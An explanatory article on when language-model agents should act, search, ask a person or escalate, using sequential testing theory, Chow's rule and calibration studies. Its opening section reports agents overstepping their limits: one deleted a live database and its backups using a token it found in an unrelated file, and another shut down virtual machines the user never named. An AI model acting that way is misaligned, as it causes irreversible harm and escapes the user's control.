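# When an autonomous agent should stop gathering information and ask a human

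## The choice between acting, searching, asking and halting

Sequential decision theory deals with choices that a decision-maker can delay to learn more. The organisers of a clinical trial can use it to decide when the results so far justify ending the trial, and someone selling a house can use it to decide when to stop advertising and accept the current offer. Waiting usually improves the choice but also has drawbacks, and the theory provides a way to weigh the two.

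The same problem now arises for software that works on a person's behalf. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks one step after another until a task is done. A step might be reading a file, running a command or querying a database. The model takes each step through a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The model then uses the result to pick the next step.

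An agent that lacks a piece of information can act, search, ask or halt. If it acts, it stops gathering information and carries out the choice that looks best now. It loses nothing if that choice is right, and if the choice is wrong, the loss is whatever harm the error does. If it searches, it gathers evidence without involving a person, by reading records or running a test. Searching takes time and computing power, and the evidence may mislead. If it asks, it uses a person's answer but still makes the decision itself. This differs from escalating, in which the agent passes the whole decision to a person or to a more capable system. Asking takes the person's attention and delays the work until a reply comes. The theory combines these into a single question fee, in the same units as the loss from an error. If the agent halts, it stops without carrying out the action and loses the value of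 the unfinished job, which may be small for a tidying-up task and considerable for a repair to a system that is already failing.

In most current software, an agent asks a question by making a tool call. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers developers a tool named AskUserQuestion. The model writes one to four questions with two to four options each, the developer's program shows them to the user, and the agent waits for an answer. The wait has no time limit, and a developer who expects slow replies can shut the program down and resume the saved session later. *Interactive Input*, from the software company Pimcore, describes a similar tool whose pause also ends if the wait times out. Some agents cannot ask, because Pimcore's tool is off unless a developer enables it and Anthropic's is unavailable to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts to do part of a job.

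A permission request reaches the user by the same route as a question but serves a different purpose. The agent has already settled on an action, such as deleting a file, and the user can allow or refuse it. An agent asks a question earlier, while it is still deciding what to do.

Some agents have guessed where they could have searched or asked. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports a case described by Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS. Crane said that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and its backups, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. In an explanation that appears in Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only a staging copy, a duplicate kept for testing, and that it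 "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the order of events shows plainly enough that the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records a case closer to the example below. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking and shut down work that was running on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. It reports that the later GPT-6 Astra does better in this respect. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to training,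 which mostly teaches language models to answer questions and teaches them little about when to ask them.

### Facts that a search can find and intentions that it may not

Whether to search or to ask depends a good deal on where the missing information is. Some of it is out in the world, such as the state of an order, the wording of a refund policy, or the date a program last wrote to a table. Information about what the person wants may exist only in that person's head.

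*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants to move to a "later" flight. One agent sensibly asks what the customer means by "later", but also asks for a ticket number that it could have retrieved with its own tools. Another retrieves the reservation and the list of flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. The paper also gives a way to tell which kind of information is missing. If different plausible readings of the request would lead to different next steps, the agent doesn't know enough about what the user wants. If the next step stays uncertain even with the reading fixed, the agent is missing a fact about the world.

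They then counted how often each gap occurs in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated retail and airline customers. GPT-5.5 labeled the steps at which an agent was uncertain, and people corrected the labels. Of these 19,022 steps, 89.1% involved uncertainty that records, rules, calculation or the conversation so far could settle, and 10.9% involved uncertainty about the user's intentions. In the largest group, 6,438 steps, the agent had to identify the right customer, order or reservation. In 645 steps, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

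So an agent that treats every doubt as a reason to ask will mostly ask the wrong party. However, the proportion should not be applied far beyond its setting, because a shop or an airline has a database and a rulebook that cover nearly everything, whereas someone who wants an essay or a new piece of software has preferences that aren't recorded anywhere. The count also weights every step equally, although misreading an intention may do more damage than a dozen missing order numbers.

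### Two tables and one instruction

Suppose a person tells an agent to delete "the old customer table", but two tables in the database, A and B, fit that description. Deleting the wrong one incurs a loss of 100. The agent can search the records, where it may find a note about a past migration or a program that still reads from one of the tables. Each lookup incurs a loss of 1 and points to the right table with probability 0.8, independently of the other lookups.

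The agent's belief is the set of probabilities that it assigns to the possibilities, here that the person meant A and that the person meant B. With nothing to choose between them it starts at 0.5 each. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

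The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A lookup that points to A has probability 0.8 if A is the right table and 0.2 if B is, so its likelihood ratio in favour of A is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. One such lookup turns even odds into 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. A second makes them 16 to 1. If a third lookup points to B, it divides the odds by 4, which brings them back to 4 to 1.

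Opposite results cancel, so the agent only needs to track the lead, which is the number of lookups favoring one table minus the number favoring the other. Two lookups for A and none for B leave the agent with the same belief as twelve for A and ten for B. With a lead of k, the odds are 4^k to 1 in favor of the leading table.

The expected loss from acting at a given belief is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Deleting the right table has a loss of 0 and deleting the wrong one has a loss of 100, so the expected loss from acting is 100 times the probability that the favoured table is the wrong one.

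| Lead | Odds for the favoured table | Belief in the favoured table | Expected loss from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 5.88 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 1.54 |

The losses leave out the time and effort spent on earlier lookups, because those are gone whatever the agent does next. The table also doesn't directly give the value of information from one more lookup, which is the expected improvement in the final decision. Calculating it requires averaging over both possible results, including the one that points the other way and shrinks the lead.

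Searches are often less informative than the one in the example. If two notes in the records both derive from the same mistaken email, the second adds no evidence, and an agent that multiplies the odds by 4 for each note will be far too confident. And if the person had a private meaning of "old" that left no trace in the records, a lookup is equally likely to point to A whichever table the person meant. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of lookups will change the odds, and the agent can find out which table was meant only from the person.

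### When a belief of 0.8 means 0.8

The expected losses are correct only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 80% of the things it calls 80% likely happen. Suppose instead that an agent reports 98.5% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. It will calculate an expected loss of 1.54 and delete the table, when the true expected loss is 20.

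Most available measurements concern a related question, whether agents can predict their own success at a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but it had succeeded in only 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded in 27%. Newer models have come out since, but the October 2026 study *Blind Spots* also found overconfidence in every model it covered. These models estimated their chances on command-line tasks from the description alone, before taking any step, and overestimated them by 13 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark and by 15 to 41 on a harder one.

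Consistent overconfidence is the easier fault to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the average gap between stated and actual frequency fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a correction cannot distinguish likely successes from likely failures. An agent that gave every one of those tasks a 35% chance of success would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but useless for choosing which ones a person should check. The uncorrected estimates were not much better for this purpose. Given one success and one failure, the probability that GPT-5.2-Codex had rated the success higher was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. For the other two models, it was 0.55 and 0.51.

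Estimating which of two tables someone meant is narrower than forecasting the outcome of a whole programming task, and agents may be better or worse at it. Still, anyone who uses an agent's stated confidence to calculate expected loss should first check that confidence against outcomes.

### Why a fixed number of lookups does badly

An agent with sound beliefs still needs a stopping rule to determine, after each piece of evidence, whether to gather more. The simplest rule fixes the number of lookups in advance. For example, the agent might make five lookups and delete the table that most of them point to. In about 33% of cases, all five agree. The agent then had a lead of 3 and an expected loss of 1.54 after the third lookup, so the last two lookups added 2 to its losses when they could have removed at most 1.54. In about 26% of cases, the five split three to two. The agent then deletes a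 table at a lead of 1, with an expected loss of 20, although continuing until one table led by 3 would have taken just under four more lookups on average and reduced the expected loss to 1.54. Raising the fixed number would leave fewer hard cases unsettled but waste more lookups on easy ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. A better rule would depend on the lead and let the number of lookups vary, as the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does.

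## The sequential probability ratio test

Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces Wald's test to a problem that the economist Milton Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis met as wartime analysts at the Statistical Research Group, a US government unit at Columbia University. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, then set out a way to choose between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or takes another observation. A factory inspector could use the test to pass or reject a batch of goods, checking few items when the batch is clearly good or bad and more when its quality is unclear.

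### The running ratio and its two boundaries

The tester tracks one number, the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. In the example of the two customer tables, the ratio in favour of A starts at 1, and each lookup multiplies or divides it by 4. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the log-likelihood ratio starts at 0 and moves up or down by about 1.39 with each lookup. The lead is the log-likelihood ratio divided by the size of that step.

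Before the first lookup, the agent sets an upper boundary U above 1 and a lower boundary L below 1. (Textbooks often call these A and B, but here those letters name the tables.) If the ratio reaches U or more, the agent stops and deletes table A. If it falls to L or less, the agent stops and deletes table B. If it is between L and U, the agent makes another lookup.

Wald tied the boundaries to the two possible errors. Let α be the probability that the agent deletes A when the person meant B, and let β be the probability that it deletes B when the person meant A. Then, approximately,

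U = (1 − β) / α

L = β / (1 − α)

This is because, by the definition of the ratio, any sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least U times as probable if the person meant A as if the person meant B. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to 1 − β if the person meant A, because the agent then deletes the right table except when it makes an error. They add up to α if the person meant B. So 1 − β is at least U × α, and U is at most (1 − β) / α. The same argument at the lower boundary shows that L is at least β / (1 − α).

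These inequalities become equations when the ratio always lands exactly on a boundary. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes one such case, in which each observation multiplies the ratio by t or 1/t and both boundaries are powers of t. The two tables are that case with t = 4. If the agent stops at a lead of 3, U is 64 and L is 1/64, and the two error probabilities are equal by symmetry. Solving 1 − α = 64α gives an error probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%.

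Suppose the agent instead aims for the conventional 5% error rate on each side. The formulas give U = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and L = 1/19. But the ratio can only be a power of 4, so it jumps from 16 to 64. Statisticians call this jump past the boundary overshoot. A lead of 2 would give an error rate of 5.9%, just above the target, so the agent has to wait for a lead of 3, which gives an error rate of 1.5%. This takes 4.85 lookups on average, about two more than the 2.94 needed for a lead of 2.

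Overshoot mostly makes the test more cautious than intended. If the agent sets the boundaries by Wald's formulas, the sum of the two actual error probabilities never exceeds the sum of the two targets, although one of them may be slightly above its own target. If no single observation can multiply the ratio by more than K, the ratio is below K × U when the test stops at the upper boundary. Overshoot therefore matters most when each piece of evidence is strong, as it is here.

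### How many lookups the test takes

The figure of 4.85 comes from a result known as Wald's identity:

expected total of the steps = expected number of steps × expected size of one step

Suppose the person meant A. Each lookup then raises A's lead by 1 with probability 0.8 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.2, so the lead grows by an average of 0.6 per lookup. When the agent stops, the lead is 3 in 64 cases out of 65 and −3 in the other, which averages 2.91. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives an average of 4.85 lookups.

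This division is valid even though the number of lookups depends on their results, because the agent decides whether to make each lookup before seeing its result. Whatever the earlier results were, the next step still averages 0.6.

A majority vote over a fixed number of lookups needs 11 lookups to be as accurate as the sequential agent. The vote picks the wrong table 2.0% of the time with 9 lookups and 1.2% with 11. The sequential agent makes fewer than half as many lookups on average because it stops early in easy cases. In 52% of cases, the first three lookups agree and it stops there. In the rest, each further pair of lookups has the same 52% chance of ending the search. About one in 40 searches goes past 11 lookups.

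The saving can be larger. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that keeps asking one or more language models a question with two possible answers until it is confident enough. The paper shows that when each reply carries little information, the best plan fixed in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential one.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

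Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test whose two error probabilities are both no greater than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem applies to two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one gives the exact probability of every possible observation. The observations must be independent and identically distributed.

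Wald and Wolfowitz assumed that the competing test has a finite expected number of observations. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same lecture course, removes that assumption when one boundary is below 1 and the other is above it, and also covers competing tests that randomise.

Under the theorem, an agent cannot shorten its average search when the person meant A by accepting a longer one when the person meant B, unless it also accepts a higher probability of at least one kind of error. The theorem concerns averages and does not limit how long any one search may take. It also does not specify which error probabilities the agent should aim for.

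### Boundaries from costs

The conventional 5% error rate does not account for the size of the loss from an error. If deleting the wrong table lost 10, an agent with 5% boundaries would still wait for a lead of 3, and its average total loss, including lookups, would be 5.0. Stopping after a single lookup would reduce that to 3.0. If the wrong deletion lost 10,000, the same agent would lose about 159 on average, while waiting for a lead of 7 would reduce the average loss to about 12.

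*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) derives the boundaries from the costs of observations and wrong actions. It first finds the best procedure when the number of observations is capped, then the best one without a cap. It solves the capped problem by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

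In the example, an agent with no lookups left has to act, with an expected loss of 50, 20, 5.88 or 1.54 at a lead of 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the agent has one lookup left and a lead of 0, it should look, because the lookup adds 1 to the loss and leaves an expected loss of 20, for a total of 21, compared with 50 for acting at once. At a lead of 1, the lookup has a probability of 0.68 of raising the lead to 2 and a probability of 0.32 of cutting it to 0. The expected loss afterwards is 0.68 × 5.88 + 0.32 × 50 = 20, the same as before, so the agent should act at once and avoid the extra loss of 1 from looking.

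With two lookups left, the agent repeats the comparison using the values just found. If a result cuts the lead from 1 to 0, the agent can now look again, which has an expected loss of 21, instead of guessing, which has an expected loss of 50. At a lead of 1, looking therefore has an expected loss of 1 + 0.68 × 5.88 + 0.32 × 21 = 11.72, compared with 20 for acting. With three lookups left, looking is also better at a lead of 2, with an expected loss of 4.93 compared with 5.88 for acting. At a lead of 3, acting is better however many lookups remain.

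So the agent should stop at a lead of 1 with one lookup left, at 2 with two left, and at 3 with three or more. The course notes *Sequential hypothesis testing* prove the general pattern: as a deadline approaches, the two thresholds never move apart. Without a deadline the thresholds stay where they are, because past lookups are already paid for and the next one is as informative as the last. The comparison then looks like this, with the cost of future lookups included:

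| Lead | Expected loss from acting now | Expected loss from looking once more and choosing well afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.38 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.38 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 2.03 |

*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* relies on a general reason why two thresholds are enough. Let p be the agent's belief that the person meant A. Any plan for searching and acting has one expected loss if the person meant A and another if the person meant B. Its overall expected loss is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, so it is a straight line in p. Among plans that start with a lookup, the lowest expected loss at each p follows the lowest of these lines, which gives a search curve that never bends upward. Deleting B at once has an expected loss of 100p, which is 0 when p is 0, while any plan that starts with a lookup has a loss of at least 1 there. The search curve therefore starts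 above the line for deleting B and can cross it only once. The same happens at the other end with deleting A, so searching is best over one unbroken range of beliefs in the middle, if it is best anywhere.

Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, applied this theory to a scientist deciding how much evidence to gather on a yes-or-no question, and the model matches the two tables exactly. From even odds, the expected total loss of an agent that stops at a lead of k is

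100 / (4^k + 1) + (k / 0.6) × (4^k − 1) / (4^k + 1)

The first term is the loss from errors and the second is the cost of the lookups, found with Wald's identity.

| Agent stops at a lead of | Probability of error | Average lookups | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.94 | 8.82 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.85 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.61 | 7.00 |

A lead of 3 is best. The best fixed number of lookups is 7, with a total of 10.33. Stopping one step too early adds 2.44 to the loss, compared with 0.62 for stopping one step too late, so an agent that is unsure where to stop should favour the longer search.

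The best lead grows slowly as errors become more serious. By Heesen's formulas, a lead of 3 is best when an error is between about 44 and 154 times as bad as a lookup. If an error is less than 3.3 times as bad, the agent should guess without searching. Each further increase of 1 in the best lead requires errors to be roughly four times worse, so making an error a thousand times worse raises the best lead only from 3 to 8. Heesen also found that if an error is no more than 100 times as bad as a lookup, waiting for a lead above 4 is never worthwhile, however reliable or unreliable the evidence.

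The costs determine the odds at which the agent should stop, 64 to 1 in this example. The evidence needed to reach those odds depends on the agent's starting odds. If earlier conversations had made A four times as likely as B, the agent would need a net two lookups favoring A, or a net four favoring B.

The agent also doesn't have to discount its evidence just because it chose when to stop. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, explains that for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the best final decision doesn't depend on the rule that ended the sampling, provided that the rule used only the data collected. A lead of 3 therefore means odds of 64 to 1 whether the agent was waiting for that lead or ran out of time. In conventional significance testing, by contrast, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good will report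 too many false findings.

### What breaks the test

These results depend on assumptions that an agent can easily violate without noticing. Suppose that a third table, C, also fits the description. The agent now needs a probability for each table, because a single ratio no longer describes its belief. Blackwell and colleagues worked through some three-way cases, and part of the structure carries over. If stopping to delete A is best at two different beliefs, it is also best at every mixture of them. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, identify this kind of convexity as the property their proof for two hypotheses relied on. With three tables, though, the regions of beliefs where stopping to delete a given table is best usually have curved borders, which the agent has to compute numerically.

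It is worse if the agent doesn't know that C exists. Suppose the person meant C and the lookups point to A and B equally often. The lead moves up and down until it reaches 3 in one direction, which takes 9 lookups on average. The agent then deletes A or B with a stated belief of 0.985, and it is certain to be wrong. The boundaries limit only the risk of confusing A with B.

The agent also needs to know how reliable its evidence is. If lookups are right 70% of the time and the agent assumes 80%, a lead of 3 gives true odds of about 12.7 to 1, so the agent errs in 7.3% of cases, nearly five times as often as it expects. If the agent is unsure how reliable the lookups are, the lead no longer contains everything it has learned. A split of twelve to ten suggests that the lookups are little better than coin tosses, while a split of two to none, with the same lead, does not. The agent therefore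 has to update its belief about the lookups' reliability along with its belief about the tables.

Dependent evidence can do as much damage. Say a lookup finds a note that points to A, and the agent then finds the same note in a backup and in an email that quotes it. If it counts all three as independent evidence, its belief in A rises to 0.985 when it should be 0.8.

A good stopping rule is still possible when observations depend on one another, and Novikov characterises the best one in *Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules*. To use it, the agent has to work with the probability of the whole sequence under each hypothesis instead of multiplying separate ratios. For the note and its two copies, the ratio for the whole sequence is 4. Few agents will have a good model of how the documents in a company's files came to repeat each other, so in practice it is safer to trace each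 finding to its origin and count each origin once.

Li, Liang and colleagues also assume independence. In their model, once the true answer is fixed, each reply depends only on which language model gave it, even if the system has already asked that language model the same question several times. This is a strong assumption, since a language model that misreads a question once may well misread it the same way again.

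### Repeated samples from a language model

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and submitting the most frequent one. The standard version draws the same number of samples for every question, which wastes samples on easy questions, just as a fixed number of lookups wastes lookups on them.

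In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) instead sample until the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one reaches a target. With two possible answers, this again means stopping once one answer leads by a set number. If the model gives its more common answer 80% of the time, a target of 95% requires a lead of 3, as in the table example.

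The calculation becomes much harder with more possible answers. The rule assumes a pattern of frequencies, such as 50% for the most common answer and 20% for the next, but does not specify which answer has which frequency. An exact calculation has to consider every way of matching answers to frequencies, and the number of ways grows as the factorial of the number of answers. Huang and colleagues prove that if the pattern is known, counting the top two answers and grouping the rest together is enough. As the target approaches certainty, this simpler method needs no more samples than the exact calculation.

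The first test of the rule used simulated questions with eight possible answers, the most common of which appeared half the time. With a target success rate of 95%, the rule took 12.4 samples on average and found the most common answer in 96.4% of trials. An earlier adaptive method that uses no information about answer frequencies took 24.6 samples on average and succeeded in 99.5% of trials, more than the target required. With a target of 99%, the rule averaged 18.1 samples and the earlier method averaged 44.1.

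The reduction in samples was smaller on real answers. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on stored responses from three models released in 2024 to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and estimated the rule's frequency patterns from other questions in the set. With a target of 99%, the rule needed 6.2 samples for Qwen-2.5-72B, compared with 8.0 for the earlier method. It needed 5.1 compared with 7.6 for GPT-4o mini, and 9.1 compared with 12.0 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. For each model, the share of correct answers differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods.

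At the 99% target, the earlier method identified each model's most common answer nearly every time, but that answer was correct for only 86% to 90% of the questions. More sampling could not have improved accuracy, because it would only have confirmed answers the method had already found.

Repeated sampling doesn't help when an agent is unsure what a person meant. Suppose an agent rereads the instruction to delete "the old customer table" 100 times, each time from scratch, and picks table A 98 times. The instruction and everything else the model has to go on are the same whether the person meant A or B, so the model would pick A just as often in either case. Each sample therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and no number of samples should change the agent's belief about what the person meant.

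The samples can still be useful because they show how the model tends to read the phrase. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may split 70 to 30 between A and B because about 70% of the people who write such an instruction in such a setting would mean A. More samples would then measure the 70% more precisely without raising it. If the agent treated each sample as a lookup with a ratio of 4, it would soon reach a lead of 3, most likely for A, and put its expected loss from deleting A at 1.54, when the true figure would be 30. To do better, the agent needs evidence whose probability depends on what the person meant, such as a message they wrote last week or their answer to a question.

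## Adding a person as a third option

When the agent cannot tell from the records which customer table the person meant, it can ask. Suppose for now that the person always answers correctly. Asking then removes the risk of deleting the wrong table but incurs a penalty, K. Let L be the loss from an error (L no longer stands for a boundary).

### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, the agent cannot search, so it must use its current belief to decide whether to act or ask. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, solved this problem for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs such as scanned characters into classes. These systems can reject an input instead of classifying it, and a person usually handles the rejected input.

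Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and asking has a loss of K. Asking is therefore better when

p < 1 − K/L

With a fee of 6 and an error loss of 100, the threshold is 0.94. An agent with a lead of 1 has a belief of 0.8 and should ask. With a lead of 2, its belief is 0.941, just above the threshold, so it should act.

A question is worth more when there are more possibilities to tell apart. With two tables, the best guess is at least 50% likely to be right, so asking is not worthwhile at a fee of 50 or more. If ten tables fitted the description equally well, the best guess would be only 10% likely to be right, and asking would be worth any fee below 90.

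Sometimes the agent should act without asking even when it is most uncertain. Suppose table B has a backup, so that wrongly deleting B loses only 10, while wrongly deleting A still loses 100. At even odds, deleting B has an expected loss of 5, which is less than a fee of 6 for asking. The agent should ask only when the probability that the person meant A is between 0.6 and 0.94. It should delete B below that range and A above it.

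Chow also found that the error rate follows from the rejection rates alone. As the fee rises from zero in small steps, the agent acts in a few more cases at each step, and the probability of an error in each new case is almost exactly K/L. Adding up the expected errors from these cases gives the overall error rate. If the system's probabilities are accurate, its owner could use this to predict how often it will be wrong without knowing any correct answers.

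### Searching, asking and acting together

An agent that can also search has to compare three options after each lookup. Let V(b) be the lowest expected loss that it can achieve from belief b onwards, leaving out what it has already spent. Then

V(b) = min(expected loss from acting, K, 1 + average of V after one more lookup)

The three terms stand for acting, asking and searching. Backward induction solves this equation in the same way as it does for two actions.

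A graph of the losses against the probability that the person meant A shows why asking is most useful near even odds. The loss from asking is a flat line at height K, because the answer is right whichever table the person meant. Without asking, the lowest achievable loss is 0 at both ends, where the agent is certain, and rises to a peak of 6.38 at even odds. If K is above 6.38, the line lies above the whole curve and the agent should never ask. If K is lower, the line crosses the curve on both sides of even odds, and asking is best between the two crossings.

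In *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, Krishnamurthy (2017) gives a short proof that if a given way of stopping is best at two beliefs, it is best at every belief between them. The same proof works for asking. The curve V never bends upward, so between two beliefs at which V equals K, it cannot dip below K. It cannot rise above K either, because the agent can always ask. V therefore equals K at every belief in between, so asking is best there too.

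The band where the agent should ask immediately is narrower than it looks on the graph without a person, because the option to ask later also makes searching better. Suppose the fee is 5 and the agent has a lead of 1. If the agent searches and asks only if the evidence falls back to even odds, its expected loss is 4.86. That is less than the fee for asking immediately, whereas searching without a person has an expected loss of 5.38.

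These are the best moves for each range of fees:

| Question fee | Even odds | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6.38 | Search | Search | Search | Act |
| 4.77 to 6.38 | Ask | Search | Search | Act |
| 2.85 to 4.77 | Ask | Ask | Search | Act |
| 1.54 to 2.85 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Act |

Below 1.54, asking is better than acting even at a lead of 3.

An agent should switch from searching to asking at the fee, K, that makes the two equally good. At a lead of 2, a lookup has a 0.765 probability of raising the lead to 3, where acting has an expected loss of 1.54. Otherwise it cuts the lead to 1, where the agent would ask. Searching at a lead of 2 therefore has an expected loss of 1 + 0.765 × 1.54 + 0.235 × K, which equals K when K is 2.85.

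An agent that starts at even odds either asks before its first lookup or never asks, because a question is worth most at even odds. Searching first and asking later makes sense only for an agent that starts out considering one possibility more likely.

Suppose the fee is 6 and earlier conversations give the agent a belief of 0.8 in table A before any lookup, which is equivalent to a lead of 1. The agent should search. If the lead reaches 3, it should delete the favoured table, and if the odds fall to even, it should ask.

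| Plan from a belief of 0.8 | Average lookups | Probability of asking | Probability of error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| Ask at once | 0 | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Search, with no person to ask | 3.85 | 0% | 1.5% | 5.38 |
| Search, and ask at even odds | 2.0 | 38% | 1.0% | 5.24 |

The expected loss of 5.24 consists of 2.0 for lookups, 2.29 for questions and 0.95 for errors. Because the fee is so close to the limit of 6.38, being able to ask a person lowers the expected loss by only 0.14 compared with searching alone. It mainly ends searches that were going badly, which nearly halves the average number of lookups.

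Chow's rule would do worse here in two ways. At a belief of 0.8, an agent following it would ask at once, for a loss of 6. If the agent started with a lead of 2, it would act, with an expected loss of 5.88, although another lookup would reduce that to 3.41. Chow's rule is right when lookups carry no information about what the person meant. At even odds, the agent should then ask if the fee is below 50, compared with 6.38 when lookups are informative.

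Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, found a similar pattern in a larger problem. Say a company wants to test whether enough of the programs that its AI writes are correct. A language model can judge each program cheaply but makes mistakes, while an expert's review is accurate but expensive. Each expert verdict settles only one program, not the whole test. The researchers extended Wald's test so that it chooses which judge to use next as well as when to stop. They proved that as the permitted error rates become very small, no valid procedure can cost substantially less. In numerical experiments, their method used almost only experts when they were cheap and almost only the language model when experts were very expensive. It saved the most when the expert's fee was in between, costing up to 36% less than using only experts or only the language model, whichever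 was cheaper.

### When the belief is about the agent's own success

The table example depends on a list of what the person might have meant. An agent partway through a long task often has no such list, but it can still estimate whether it will succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) bases a stopping rule on that estimate. In the paper, a small language model writes an answer step by step and can pass the task to a larger model after each step.

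Let B be the probability that the small model's finished answer would be right, and let q be the probability that the larger model's would be. Each further step by the small model costs c, and escalating costs K. With n steps left, finishing alone has an expected loss of nc + (1 − B) × L, and escalating has one of K + (1 − q) × L. Escalating is better when

B < q − K/L + nc/L

If no steps are left and the larger model is always right, this is Chow's rule. The agent escalates more readily when the helper is reliable, when escalation carries a small penalty, or when finishing alone would take many more steps.

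Here the agent escalates below a single threshold rather than within a band, because a low belief in success always favours escalation. The table example has a band because a low belief in table A is a high belief in table B. If we instead measure the belief in whichever table is more likely, which runs from 0.5 to 1, asking is best at the low end there too.

The formula compares escalating now with finishing alone, but leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Waiting can help because the agent can choose differently depending on what it learns, even though its belief after the next step will on average equal its belief now. For example, a lookup at a belief of 0.8 leads to 0.941 with probability 0.68 and to 0.5 with probability 0.32, which average 0.8. Shaikh proves that the best policy still has one threshold at each step, and calculates the thresholds by backward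 induction. They can rise or fall as the task goes on.

In Shaikh's simulation, the small model took 40 steps and was right 60% of the time, and the larger model was right 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for escalation and 0.002 for each step. The formula gave a threshold of 0.828 at the first step, above the starting belief of 0.60, so the agent escalated 62% of tasks after a single step. The best policy kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step, when it rose to 0.75. This policy escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the formula, and answered 96.0% correctly, compared with 93.4%, with a lower total penalty. A tuned constant threshold did almost as well, with 95.8% correct and the same total penalty as the best policy.

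### A test on code models

Shaikh then tested the approach on 257 short programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models released in 2024. The smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the larger, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. A statistical model estimated the smaller version's chance of success from three running averages that measured its confidence in each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote.

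When the agent could escalate to the larger model partway through an answer, the two models together solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. The agent escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Letting the small model finish every answer and then escalating the least certain ones solved 75.0% of the tasks, but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although each token from the larger model takes more computation, so the pair used more computation than the small model alone even when it generated fewer tokens.

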